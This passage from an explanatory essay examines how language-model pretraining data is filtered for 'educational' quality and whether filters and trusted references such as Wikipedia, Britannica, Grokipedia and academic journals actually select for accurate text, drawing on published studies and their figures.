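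The prompt also works against one kind of prestige. Penedo and colleagues aimed it at school-level knowledge so that Llama 3 would not favour highly technical pages, such as abstracts from the research archive arXiv. A teacher's worksheet on fractions can therefore outscore a famous mathematician's paper. But the correction may be incomplete. In its documentation for the small model, the *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, Hugging Face warns that the model "might overfit to academic looking content" at higher scores, and recommends a cut-off of 3.

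### How well the small model copies the large one

Penedo and colleagues report that the classifier achieved an F1 score of 82% at the cut-off of 3. This score measures only how well the classifier agreed with Llama 3's ratings. It combines the share of kept pages that Llama 3 rated at least 3 with the share of pages rated at least 3 that the classifier kept.

The detailed counts that Hugging Face published for 46,867 test pages show a weaker result than its published F1 of 82%. Llama 3 gave 4,339 of those pages a score of 3 or more, and the classifier kept 2,679 of them, or 62%. The classifier kept 3,513 pages in total, and 76% of those had a Llama 3 score of 3 or more. Together, the two percentages give an F1 of 68%. The published 82% is probably an average of this figure and the 97% F1 for rejected pages, which are easy to get right because they make up more than nine-tenths of the total.

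Most of the mistakes are near misses. Of the 834 pages that the classifier kept against Llama 3's judgement, Llama 3 gave 764 a score of 2. But the classifier also dropped nearly two in five of the pages that Llama 3 considered educational, adding its own errors to any that Llama 3 made.

### What the filter kept

According to Hugging Face's online report *FineWeb*, the cut-off of 3 removed 92% of the collection and left 1.3 trillion tokens. Hugging Face also released a looser version with a cut-off of 2, which contains 5.4 trillion tokens.

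To measure the effect, Penedo and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. Filtering raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, which has school science questions. The MMLU gain is larger than it looks, because random guessing among four options already gets 25%. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the share of answers it knows rose from about 11% to 16%. Accuracy fell slightly on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

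The filter changed the mix of subjects as well. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages on education, history and politics than FineWeb does, and a smaller share on business, law, film, travel and property. Penedo and colleagues also compared how well the two models predicted various kinds of text. They measured this by *perplexity*, where a value of 10 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Lower is better:

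| Text to predict | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia on mathematics | 14.9 | 14.2 |
| Wikipedia on physical sciences | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Wikipedia on the arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in white American English | 99 | 192 |
| Tweets in African American English | 247 | 575 |

Although the prompt targeted school-level material, the model trained on filtered data became much better at predicting research papers. Within Wikipedia, it improved on science and got worse on entertainment, so the filter selects partly by subject and not just for encyclopedic prose. Both groups of tweets became harder to predict. Perplexity more than doubled for tweets in African American English, where it was already high, and slightly less than doubled for the others. The filter therefore does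 the most harm to people who write informally or about subjects outside the curriculum.

### Reddit explanations against Wikipedia

*DataComp-LM*, published the same month, June 2024, compared ways of selecting data by holding the model and training recipe fixed and changing only the training text. In one experiment, the DCLM team used a classifier of the same general kind as GPT-3's and changed only the reference corpus.

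Three of the choices were conventional: Wikipedia, an open copy of WebText, and a mixture like GPT-3's. The fourth combined two less prestigious sources. OpenHermes 2.5 is a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for training chatbots. The other source was high-scoring posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each classifier kept the top 10% of pages, and the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 140 billion tokens of the result:

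| Reference corpus | Core (22 tests) | MMLU | Extended (53 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
| GPT-3-style mixture | 37.5 | 24.4 | 20.0 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 | 19.1 |
| Open copy of WebText | 34.7 | 25.0 | 18.7 |

The Core and Extended scores are averages on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The MMLU column shows accuracy without this rescaling, and two of the four models did no better than guessing on it, so the Core column is more informative. Filtering with instructions and Reddit explanations as the reference corpus gave a Core score 5.3 points higher than filtering with Wikipedia. A corpus's reputation was evidently a poor guide to its usefulness as a reference for the filter.

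DCLM also tested PageRank as a filter by training smaller models, with about a billion parameters, on the fifth of pages that ranked highest. The Core score was 26.1, compared with 27.5 for the same collection without that filter and 30.2 for the classifier based on instructions and explanations. The team could not run enough repeats to measure chance variation, so the safest conclusion is that selecting by links did not help. Rules against spam and repetition had already removed many of the pages that PageRank is good at catching.

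A third experiment replaced one third of the web text with sources that developers usually consider high-quality, including Wikipedia, books, research papers and code. This raised the Core score from 23.7 to 25.9 for C4, an older and lightly filtered corpus, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 for DCLM's own corpus. Range restriction would produce this pattern. Well-regarded sources are better than the average web page, but for these tests they may be no better than pages chosen by a good filter. However, the mixture included code, which the tests mostly do not cover, so Wikipedia and the books may not have caused the drop.

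### Newer recipes

Both filters discard about nine-tenths of the text, which leaves too little for developers who train on 15 trillion tokens. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) tried to recover some of the discarded text in *Nemotron-CC*, a corpus from the chip company Nvidia. They trained two new educational-value classifiers on the pages that Hugging Face had used, with scores from two other large models, Mixtral and Nemotron. They added DCLM's classifier as a third.

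Each classifier ranks every page and divides the ranking into 20 equal groups, numbered 0 to 19. A page's final score is the highest of its three group numbers. If DCLM's classifier puts a page in group 19 and the other two put it in group 6, the page scores 19. The top group would contain 5% of pages if the three classifiers agreed perfectly and 15% if they never agreed. It holds 12.6% of the tokens. The comparison is rough because pages vary in length, but it suggests that the classifiers disagree about most of the pages in the top group.

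Su and colleagues tested the quality of each of the 20 groups of text rather than assuming that a higher score meant better text. They continued training a partly trained model with extra text from one group at a time and measured its average result on nine tests. They then used the results to sort the groups into five quality levels, from low to high.

They also rewrote much of the text. Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, turned 403 billion tokens of low-scoring pages into 336 billion tokens of Wikipedia-style prose. Its task was to remove noise and keep the useful information, with only the original page as a source. Any false claim it kept would therefore enter the corpus in the style of an encyclopedia. From the highest-scoring pages, the same model produced summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers, some of them multiple-choice.

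Models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens scored 59.0% on MMLU with web text from the highest-quality part of Nemotron-CC, 53.4% with text from DCLM's corpus and 42.9% with text from FineWeb-Edu. The comparison puts FineWeb-Edu at a disadvantage because it has only about 0.2 trillion tokens once near-duplicates are removed, so its model was trained on the same text several times.

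Ultra-FineWeb goes further by using test results to choose the examples from which its classifier learns. *MiniCPM4* (MiniCPM Team, 2025) reports that the team fed each candidate set to a nearly finished model during the last steps of training and preferred the sets that improved its test results most. The team then applied the classifier to FineWeb and a Chinese counterpart. The team's finished 8-billion-parameter model performed about as well as Qwen3-8B, a similar model from Alibaba, with 22% as much training text.

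Some developers now put test questions into the reference corpus. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) describes filters for several languages whose examples of good text include questions from MMLU and from INCLUDE, a multilingual exam collection, along with chatbot conversations and answers based on Wikipedia. French text selected by a classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic produced a better model than French text selected by a classifier trained on French. Turki and colleagues say they cannot tell whether such classifiers detect meaning or formatting that is common to the examples in every language.

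GPT-3's developers chose their reference corpus largely by reputation. In these newer recipes, a text counts as good if it raises a model's test scores, and a publisher's standing matters only if it correlates with higher scores.

### The same facts in Wikipedia style

If an educational-value classifier responded only to what a page teaches, rewording the page should not change its score much. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this on 100,000 random pages from FineWeb. They had a large language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite each page in the style of Wikipedia. Its instructions were to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. Three classifiers then scored both versions:

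| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that newly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC, trained on Mixtral's scores | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC, trained on Nemotron's scores | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column shows the share of pages that scored 2 or less in the original and at least 3 after rewriting. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz report about 7% for FineWeb-Edu in their abstract, but their results section lists 6% for FineWeb-Edu and 7% for the classifier trained on Mixtral's scores. The results section is probably more reliable, since it lists all three classifiers.

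The FineWeb-Edu classifier kept only 7.5% of pages in Hugging Face's test set. If the 6% is a share of all the pages tested, rewriting could increase the number admitted by as much as 80%.

The effect varies widely from page to page. A customer's review of a chocolate and rose tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds up to a passing 3. The rewritten version has a heading about a "notable cup of tea" and calls the reviewer "a user". A blogger's invitation to swap haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. A lesson on binary code, already suited to the classroom, went from 4.17 to 4.15. In a second experiment, with 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, the average score rose in every area.

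The rewriting may have made the pages better. FineWeb-Edu's prompt rewards coherence and clear style, so a tidier page deserves a higher score by its criteria. Su and colleagues report that rewriting low-scoring pages improved the models trained on them. A student might also find the tidy version of a rambling page on volcanoes easier to learn from. This explanation is weaker for the tea review, which is no more relevant to a school curriculum after rewriting than before. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask teachers to rate both versions without telling them which was which.

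For accuracy, it doesn't matter which explanation is right. If both versions state the same facts, they are equally accurate, and any difference in score must come from something else. The facts may sometimes have differed, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces some errors. The rewritten lesson on binary code, for instance, ends with a new sentence recommending it to teachers, but changes of this kind would not make pages more accurate.

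The researchers also asked whether the fault lay with the small classifiers or with the large model whose scores were used to train them. Master's students scored 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu prompt, with three students rating each page. Their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. This gap probably overstates how much the large model overrates pages. The researchers chose pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, and they took equal numbers from each level of the large model's scores. Because high scores are rare, this method over-represents pages that the model had rated too highly by chance, and the students would tend to score such pages lower even if the model were right on average. The students were also studying language processing, not teaching.

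Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that someone could plant propaganda in training data by restyling it to pass a filter. Ordinary publishers may also restyle text in ways that help it pass, without intending to. Hugging Face found that phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", became much more common in Common Crawl after ChatGPT's release. An orderly, impersonal style was some evidence of care when it took an editor's time, but it is weaker evidence now that a language model can give any text that style in seconds.

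### Removing noise

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) found that filters trained to find web pages like those in a reference corpus often fail to do so. They trained 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered with five reference corpora at various levels of strictness. They then measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the school science test, and how well it predicted the reference corpus.

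Stricter filtering generally improved the test results. The models also predicted the reference corpus better at first, but as filtering became stricter still, their predictions got worse in every case except one. With two of the corpora, a model trained on strictly filtered text predicted the reference corpus less well than a model trained on unfiltered text.

The explanation lies in how the classifier scores a page. An ideal classifier of this type compares how common a kind of page is in the reference corpus with how common it is in the crawl:

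score = share of reference corpus / (share of reference corpus + share of crawl)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are three kinds of page:

| Kind of page | Share of reference corpus | Share of crawl | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| News reports | 60% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Textbook chapters | 40% | 4% | 0.91 |
| Everything else | 0% | 66% | 0 |

A mild filter that keeps the top 34% of the crawl removes "everything else" and leaves news and textbooks, which is fairly close to the reference corpus. A strict filter that keeps the top 4% leaves only textbooks, the pages least like the rest of the web. A model trained on those would be bad at predicting news, which makes up most of the reference corpus.

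Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by dividing one reference corpus into ten parts by the classifier's own scores. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring part and sharply worse at predicting the bottom one. In another experiment, they used a filter to build a reference corpus large enough to train on directly. A second filter then selected 1% of web text by comparing it with that corpus. A model trained on the reference corpus got 50.1% on the test, while one trained on the selected web text got 53.8%. They conclude that such filters are useful mainly for removing bad text at scale.

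Their evidence only partly fits that conclusion. If filters helped just by removing junk, the benefit should level off once the junk was gone, but test results usually kept improving as the filter discarded more ordinary pages. Much of the benefit of strict filtering may come from selecting text that resembles the test, since the reference corpus that led to the best results on ARC-Easy was a set of 2,250 ARC-Easy questions.

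The experiments used small models and relied mainly on one test. They also apply more directly to DCLM and GPT-3 than to FineWeb-Edu, whose classifier predicts a score rather than comparing two collections. Still, they weaken the idea that a filter based on a prestigious reference corpus selects pages with the same virtues.

Removing junk doesn't necessarily raise accuracy either. Menus, scrambled text and cookie notices contain few checkable claims, so removing them hardly changes the share of claims that are true. That share rises if the filter removes pages that make false claims, such as advertisements for fake cures.

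### Do better test scores mean more accurate text?

Developers defend these filters by their results. They train identical models on filtered and unfiltered text, and conclude that the filtered text is better because the model trained on it does better on standard tests. This is a much stronger argument than an appeal to Wikipedia's standing, because a filter can fail this test, as PageRank did in DCLM's experiment.

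Test results are also evidence about accuracy. A model trained on pages full of false chemistry would choose wrong answers in a chemistry exam, so the large gain on ARC makes it unlikely that FineWeb-Edu's filter admits a large amount of bad science. Leaked questions do not seem to explain such gains, at least for DCLM. When its developers removed passages that overlapped with MMLU questions and retrained the model, its MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%.

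But a corpus can raise exam results without being any more accurate. Suppose that 5% of an unfiltered corpus and 20% of a filtered one concern school subjects, and that 90% of the claims in both are true. For the same amount of training text, the filtered corpus contains four times as many true statements about school subjects, so a model trained on it should do better in exams. This is a realistic possibility for FineWeb-Edu, which shifts towards curriculum subjects and away from business, film and travel. Penedo and colleagues note that they tested only on academic benchmarks, and that tests closer to how people use language models might be more reliable.

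The format of the text may also raise test scores. DCLM's winning reference corpus consists of questions and answers, and the best part of Nemotron-CC includes multiple-choice questions that a model wrote from web pages. Training on this format could make a model better at answering test questions without adding to its knowledge. That would be useful in a chatbot, but it would not show that the selected pages are more accurate.

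A test is weaker evidence of a filter's merits if it was used to design the filter. Hugging Face chose its cut-off by test performance, Su and colleagues used test performance to label their text, and Turki and colleagues included questions from MMLU and INCLUDE among their examples of good text, then evaluated models on both tests. Turki and colleagues also report more convincing results from tests that played no part in the design. In Chinese, their filter raised accuracy from 35% to 42% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and from 59% to 61% on a test of cause and effect. These gains suggest that the filters select for more than exam style, though neither test checks factual knowledge.

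No published study appears to have fact-checked the pages that an educational-value classifier keeps and drops, which would directly test whether it selects for accuracy. In the closest study, a 2022 audit, Gururangan and colleagues found that GPT-3's filter barely distinguished reliable news outlets from unreliable ones, but they tested an older filter and rated outlets rather than claims.

Such a study would cost far less than training a model. Hugging Face has released its classifier and both versions of its corpus, so anyone can sample kept and dropped pages. Checking about 700 claims from each group would usually be enough to detect a difference between 90% and 85% accuracy, though somewhat more claims would be needed if several came from each page. The researchers would need to compare pages on the same subject, because school science may be easier to get right than travel advice. They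 should also check claims from beyond the first 512 tokens, because the classifier doesn't process that text.

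## Wikipedia as the common yardstick

Google's raters look companies up on Wikipedia, several quality filters are trained on its articles or on the pages it cites, and rewriting a page in Wikipedia's style can get it past an educational-value classifier. Each practice assumes that Wikipedia is a good model of writing or a good judge of other publishers. Experts have checked its articles for two decades, and in science and medicine they have usually found few outright errors but many gaps. There is much less evidence about how well its editors judge other publishers.

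### Nature's comparison with Britannica

The best-known check of Wikipedia's accuracy appeared in *Nature* in December 2005, in a news article by Jim Giles called *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*. Reporters took entries on 50 scientific topics from the websites of Wikipedia and *Encyclopædia Britannica* and sent each pair to an expert without saying which encyclopedia each entry came from. In the 42 usable reviews they received, they counted 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia (about four per article) and 123 in Britannica (about three). Each encyclopedia had four serious errors, such as a misreading of an important concept.

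Wikipedia had 32% more faults than Britannica. One article, on the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev, had 19 faults in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica, and those 11 extra faults account for more than a quarter of the total gap. With so few articles, a different choice of topics could have changed the gap noticeably.

Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) demanded that Nature retract its study. It complained that the reviewer of Britannica's 6,000-word article on lipids saw only the 350-word introduction, then faulted the article for omitting things that the rest of it covered. Another reviewer received a passage on a chemical reaction that Nature had stitched together from two articles. Nature also accepted its reviewers' claims without checking them, including one reviewer's objection to "Crotone", the preferred spelling of an Italian town's name.

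Nature (2006) refused to retract. Its editors said they had shortened a few entries from both encyclopedias to make the lengths comparable. They conceded that some reviewers might have been wrong, but argued that such mistakes would not favour either side, because the reviewers did not know which encyclopedia they were reading. They also noted that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points.

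Hiding the source from reviewers addresses the complaint about mistaken reviewers well, but the complaint about excerpts less well. If Nature cut Britannica's entries more often or more deeply, reviewers would have recorded more false omissions for Britannica, and Nature did not say how many entries it had cut from each side. The totals also can't yield an accuracy rate, because they mix errors with omissions and nobody counted the statements in the articles. The comparison does show that a large difference in prestige went with a modest difference in faults. Britannica had scholarly contributors and a reputation built over more than two centuries, while Wikipedia was four years old and anyone could edit it.

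### Errors and omissions in medicine

Medical researchers have separated errors from omissions more carefully. *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (Kräenbring, Monzon Penza and colleagues, 2014) compared the German Wikipedia with two standard textbooks on 100 drugs, picked at random from a list that medical students in Munich have to learn. It checked Wikipedia for the statements about each drug that appeared in both textbooks. Wikipedia agreed with the textbooks 99.7% of the time but lacked 224 of the statements, or 16%. The gaps were largest in pharmacokinetics, which covers how the body absorbs and removes a drug. Six lecturers judged 84 of these missing statements to be important for teaching. A smaller comparison, of 50 drugs in the English Wikipedia, found similar accuracy and fewer gaps.

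The design favored Wikipedia on accuracy. The two German textbooks overlapped by only about 55%, and the test excluded facts on which they differed or which only one of them mentioned. It also didn't check anything in Wikipedia that was missing from the textbooks.

Researchers who expect Wikipedia to meet doctors' needs rate it lower. Kräenbring and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Medscape Drug Reference, an online database, had answers to 82.5% of a set of questions about drugs, while Wikipedia had answers to 40%. Some of the missing answers concerned doses, which Wikipedia's style guide discourages editors from giving in detail. McGill University's *Can You Trust Dr. Wikipedia?* reports that a 2023 investigation of articles on 100 chemotherapy drugs rated nearly two-thirds of them as poor, again because of missing information. A patient can come to harm if an article leaves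 out a dangerous interaction, even if every sentence in it is true.

Hasty and colleagues reached a harsher verdict in 2014. Two reviewers checked each of ten Wikipedia articles on costly conditions, such as diabetes and back pain, against the medical literature. The trade publication Health Imaging reported that nine of the ten articles disagreed significantly with that literature. But *Wikipedia vs Peer-Reviewed Medical Literature*, Chen's letter to the journal, showed that the statistics were faulty. For osteoarthritis, the test compared the 4 statements that one reviewer marked as mismatches with the 19 that the other reviewer marked as matches. Swapping the order of the two reviewers changes the p-value from 0.003 to 0.522, which is not significant.

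In Chen's recalculation, an average of 78% of the statements matched the literature, ranging from 66% to 91% across the ten conditions. A statement that a reviewer could not match isn't necessarily wrong, so 78% is best read as a minimum. The reviewers also chose their own comparison articles, which critics objected to in *Wikipedia vs Peer-Reviewed Medical Literature*, another letter under the same title. Much of the gap between 78% and 99.7% probably comes from the choice of standard, since it is easier to match statements to two textbooks that agree than to whatever articles a reviewer happens to find.

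*Situating Wikipedia as a health information resource in various contexts*, a 2020 review of 89 studies, found the same inconsistency across the field. One of the few findings the quality studies agreed on was that Wikipedia's medical articles are too hard for many of the people who need them.

### Checks from 2025

Wikipedia may be at its most accurate in science and medicine, because both have good reference works and attract knowledgeable editors. Reporters at the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung*, a German Sunday newspaper, checked 1,000 articles chosen at random from the whole German edition. According to Heise's *Wikipedia criticized for many errors and outdated information*, they used AI to flag suspicious passages and counted an error only if two human checkers were convinced. At least 20% of the articles contained outdated information, and almost as many contained something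 that had never been correct. One article put the number of Indonesian speakers at 160 million, although it passed 200 million long ago. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, replied that Wikipedia is an encyclopedia, not a news site, and that its volunteers weigh relevance as well as timeliness.

Wikipedia's featured articles, which have passed a review for accuracy and make up only 0.1% of all articles, also contain errors. In *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Bayer (2025) asked GPT-5 to find at least one error in the English edition's featured article every day for a month. Bayer, a Wikipedia editor since 2003, checked each alleged error himself and accepted at least one in 28 of the 31 articles. In one article, an apparent vandal had changed the number of floors in a New York skyscraper in 2020, and the wrong number had remained for five years.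 Another article converted five miles to ten kilometres.

The 90% in Bayer's title sounds worse than it is. If a long article makes 300 claims, each with a 99% chance of being right, it still has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error.

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) came closer to an error rate per claim in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. They drew 700 facts at random from the English Wikipedia of November 2024 and used an AI system to search the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample. The true rate of contradictions that the system can find is probably between 1.6% and 5.0%. In a separate collection of contradictions, more than half were numerical, and many of those were off by one, such as a date one year out.

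The 3.3% figure only approximates an error rate. It can include correct statements that conflict with incorrect ones, and it misses errors that nothing else on Wikipedia contradicts. The 2025 results fit an encyclopedia that gets the great majority of its claims right but has a mistake somewhere in most of its long articles.

Wikipedia editors correct some errors faster than others. In 2008 the philosopher P. D. Magnus tested this by inserting 36 false statements into articles on well-known philosophers. Scientific American's *Wikipedia at 25* reports that other editors removed more than a third of them within 48 hours, so more than half may have lasted longer.

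A developer who builds a filter on Wikipedia needs to know how Wikipedia compares with ordinary web pages on the same subjects, but none of these checks includes such pages.

### Who edits, and what is missing

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but a small minority of editors writes most of it. Wikimedia Foundation surveys have repeatedly found that the large majority of editors are men, and Europeans and North Americans are heavily represented. Popular articles still have many editors. The German drug articles in Kräenbring and colleagues' sample averaged 263 edits by 143 editors, including about 51 anonymous editors and 19 bots.

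Wikipedia's coverage depends on its editors' interests and the sources they can find. Only about a fifth of the English edition's biographies are of women, and the edition has less on Africa, Latin America and much of Asia than on Europe and North America. Some of these gaps come from gaps in published sources, because editors may write only about subjects those sources have already covered. If newspapers ignored a scientist in 1950, an editor today may have too little to cite. A filter trained on Wikipedia will then have fewer examples of writing about such people, even though a missing biography doesn't make Wikipedia less accurate.

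An article can also be slanted while every sentence in it is true. In "Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?" (2018), the economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared nearly 4,000 pairs of articles on US politics in Wikipedia and Britannica. They counted phrases that one party in Congress uses more than the other. Wikipedia leaned further towards the Democrats' phrases than Britannica did. The difference was smaller for articles with many revisions, and it nearly disappeared when measured per word, because Wikipedia's articles are longer. Word choice is only a rough sign of slant, since a policy's accepted name may also be the one a party prefers.

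### Rules about sources

Wikipedia's editors check whether a reliable source has published a statement, rather than trying to establish for themselves whether it is true. Wikipedia's verifiability policy calls for independent, published sources "with a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy", and editors consider the author, the publication and the publisher as well as the work itself. Relying on sources makes sense because anyone can open the page a volunteer cites, while a volunteer using a pseudonym can't prove that she is a chemist.

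Editors long summed up the rule as "verifiability, not truth", and they concede in Wikipedia's *Verifiability, and truth* that false statements have entered articles because a reliable source printed them. Bayer seems to have found one in the article on the actor Chris Pratt, which stated that *People* magazine had placed him second on its 2014 list of the sexiest men alive. Bayer thinks the magazine probably never gave an official second place, but the claim was properly cited to a HuffPost article that said it had.

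In 2018, editors of the English Wikipedia began a public list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, which records the results of their discussions about outlets and covers only those they have discussed repeatedly. According to Wikipedia's article about the list, *Perennial sources list*, an outlet can be graded generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable, deprecated (editors should normally not cite it for facts) or blacklisted. The list's introduction warns that context matters a great deal. For example, a good newspaper may be a poor source for a medical claim.

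### The Daily Mail decision

The *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid with one of the world's most popular news websites, became the first source Wikipedia deprecated, in 2017. After a formal discussion, editors concluded that it had a "reputation for poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication", according to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page. Later proposals to deprecate other outlets usually borrow this language.

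The verdict mixes a track record with a reputation. People can document poor fact-checking and fabrication, and there were cases to point to. In 2011 the *Mail*'s website briefly reported that Amanda Knox, an American convicted of murder in Italy, had lost an appeal that she had in fact won, and it described reactions in court to the loss. But the verdict cites the paper's reputation for such failures and gives no error rate. The *Mail* replied that it and its website had published more than half a million stories in the previous year, and that the press regulator had upheld only a handful of complaints about accuracy.

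Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. A collection of bad stories doesn't show what share of a paper's stories are bad, and any paper that publishes hundreds of thousands of stories will have some. A count of upheld complaints misses every error that nobody reported to the regulator. A proper test would check random stories from the *Mail* and from a paper with a better grade, but editors did not need one to reach their decision.

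Other grades rest more plainly on reputation. In 2025 editors graded the website Science-Based Medicine as generally reliable. Wikipedia's perennial sources list gives three reasons: a credible editorial board, robust editorial guidelines, and citations by other reliable sources. The board and guidelines are part of how the site works and might well predict accuracy. The citations are endorsements, and none of the three is a count of the site's errors.

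Still, Wikipedia's editors do not choose sources by fame alone. The *Daily Mail* was among the largest sources in the open copy of the Reddit-based WebText, so filters trained on WebText and filters trained on pages cited by Wikipedia start from different judgements of the newspaper.

### Sanger's proposals and the political dispute

Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Jimmy Wales in 2001 and left a year later, published nine proposals for reforming it in autumn 2025. He wants editors to abolish source blacklists, reveal who the most powerful editors are, allow competing articles on the same subject and let the public rate articles. He argues that the graded list shuts out conservative outlets and so biases the articles. Republican Senator Ted Cruz made a similar complaint to the Wikimedia Foundation in October 2025. He pointed out that the list rates CNN and MSNBC as generally reliable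 but Fox News as generally unreliable on politics and science.

The foundation usually replies that volunteers set the editorial rules in discussions that anyone can read. Wikipedia's perennial sources list also contains judgements against the left. Editors deprecated the left-wing site Occupy Democrats in 2018, a decision the list compares with the one on the *Daily Mail*. They have reached no consensus on the left-leaning magazine *Salon*, which many of them consider biased. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) offers a more general defence, treating the attack on open editing as elitism because it ties legitimacy to a contributor's status instead of the quality of the content. By the same reasoning, editors ought to judge an outlet by its stories, not its name.

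The dispute depends on whether the conservative outlets with low grades make more errors than the liberal ones with high grades, which nobody seems to have measured. If they do, an accurate list would look lopsided, but if the error rates are similar, the difference in grades is bias. Checking a random sample of the outlets' news reports could show which is true, whereas counting how many outlets from each side hold each grade cannot.

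Not all of Sanger's remedies would make the process select for accuracy. Competing articles would make disagreements visible, but a reader or a filter would still have to choose between the articles. Public ratings would measure what readers like, as Reddit's votes do.

### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched a rival encyclopedia, Grokipedia, in October 2025. Its language model, Grok, writes the articles, many by adapting Wikipedia's. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared the two. Grokipedia articles that carry Wikipedia's Creative Commons licence were on average 90% similar to their Wikipedia counterparts, and the others were 77% similar. Of the 100 websites that each encyclopedia cites most, 57 are the same. Grokipedia cites twice as many sources, with more academic, government and user-generated pages, while Wikipedia relies more on news.

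Grokipedia also cites more sources that Wikipedia's editors rate poorly. Among articles without the licence, Grokipedia's version was 3.2 times as likely as Wikipedia's to cite a source those editors consider generally unreliable, and 13 times as likely to cite a blacklisted one. Across the site, Grokipedia cited Stormfront, a neo-Nazi website, 42 times and InfoWars, which promotes conspiracy theories, 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither.

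Part of the gap comes from article length. An article with twice as many citations has up to twice the chance of including a bad one, even if its sources are no worse on average. That could explain much of the 3.2 figure but little of the 13. The source grades also come partly from Wikipedia's own editors, so the comparison partly measures how far Grokipedia agrees with them. This hardly matters for Stormfront, which few people would trust, but it matters for the many outlets in the middle.

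Comparing the quality of their sources doesn't show which encyclopedia is more accurate. Because so much of the text is similar, many sentences in a random sample would be nearly the same in both. It would be more useful to pick statements on which the two disagree, hide where each came from, and check them against court records, official statistics or other original documents.

Readers can see less of how errors are handled on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. PolitiFact (2025) found in November that registered users could suggest edits to Grokipedia but nobody could view what had changed, and that it was unclear whether a person or Grok decided on corrections. Wikipedia keeps a public history of every article, which let Bayer trace the skyscraper's false floor count to an edit in 2020.

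### How trust could go round in a circle

Suppose a newspaper has a good reputation, and Wikipedia's editors grade it as reliable and cite it often. A Google rater who looks the paper up on Wikipedia reads about its prizes and gives its website a high rating. A filter trained on pages cited by Wikipedia, as LLaMA's was, favours pages worded like the paper's. Editors searching for sources find the paper near the top of the results and cite it again. Everyone in this chain may act sensibly, but none of them has to check any of the paper's stories. By Goldman's reasoning, the later endorsements add little evidence to the first.

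Nobody has measured how strong this circle is, and several of its links are weak because raters affect rankings only indirectly and filters respond only to wording. Wikipedia's editors sometimes reject a famous source, and readers add outside evidence when they correct an article from an original document.

Without limits on their use, language models could also learn an error from Wikipedia and help write it into another article, which would then seem to confirm the first. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains new contributors, describes finding more and more text with signs of AI writing in the first half of 2025. English Wikipedia has since adopted a guideline against using language models to generate new articles.

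Editors could avoid this circularity by grading each outlet on its track record, using a random sample of its factual claims with the outlet's name removed before anyone checks them. Telling an outlet that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time would take about 430 claims from each. For 100 heavily cited outlets, that is 43,000 claims, a lot for volunteers but more manageable if software does the first pass, as it did for the German newspaper. The checkers would have to use original records where possible, because checking claims against outlets that already had good grades would favor those outlets.

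Counting published corrections would be easier but could mislead, because an outlet that never publishes any would have a perfect score. A fair record needs both the errors that independent checkers find and the share of them that the outlet corrects.

Some errors can be found without trusting any outlet. Arithmetic shows that five miles is not ten kilometres, and Semnani and colleagues' system detects errors by finding passages that contradict each other. Developers could run such checks on their training data. They could train one filter on Wikipedia and another on pages whose claims had passed a check, regardless of publisher, then compare the accuracy of the pages each filter keeps.

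## Academic journals: does rank predict reliability?

Scholarly journals are among the sources Wikipedia's editors trust most, and developers of open language models deliberately collect academic papers. Journals use peer review, in which other researchers check a manuscript before publication, but they differ greatly in prestige. Researchers have tested whether prestigious journals are more reliable by examining the methods of published studies and by repeating the studies. So far, the prestigious journals do not seem to be more reliable, at least among journals that are already respectable.

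### Academic papers in open corpora

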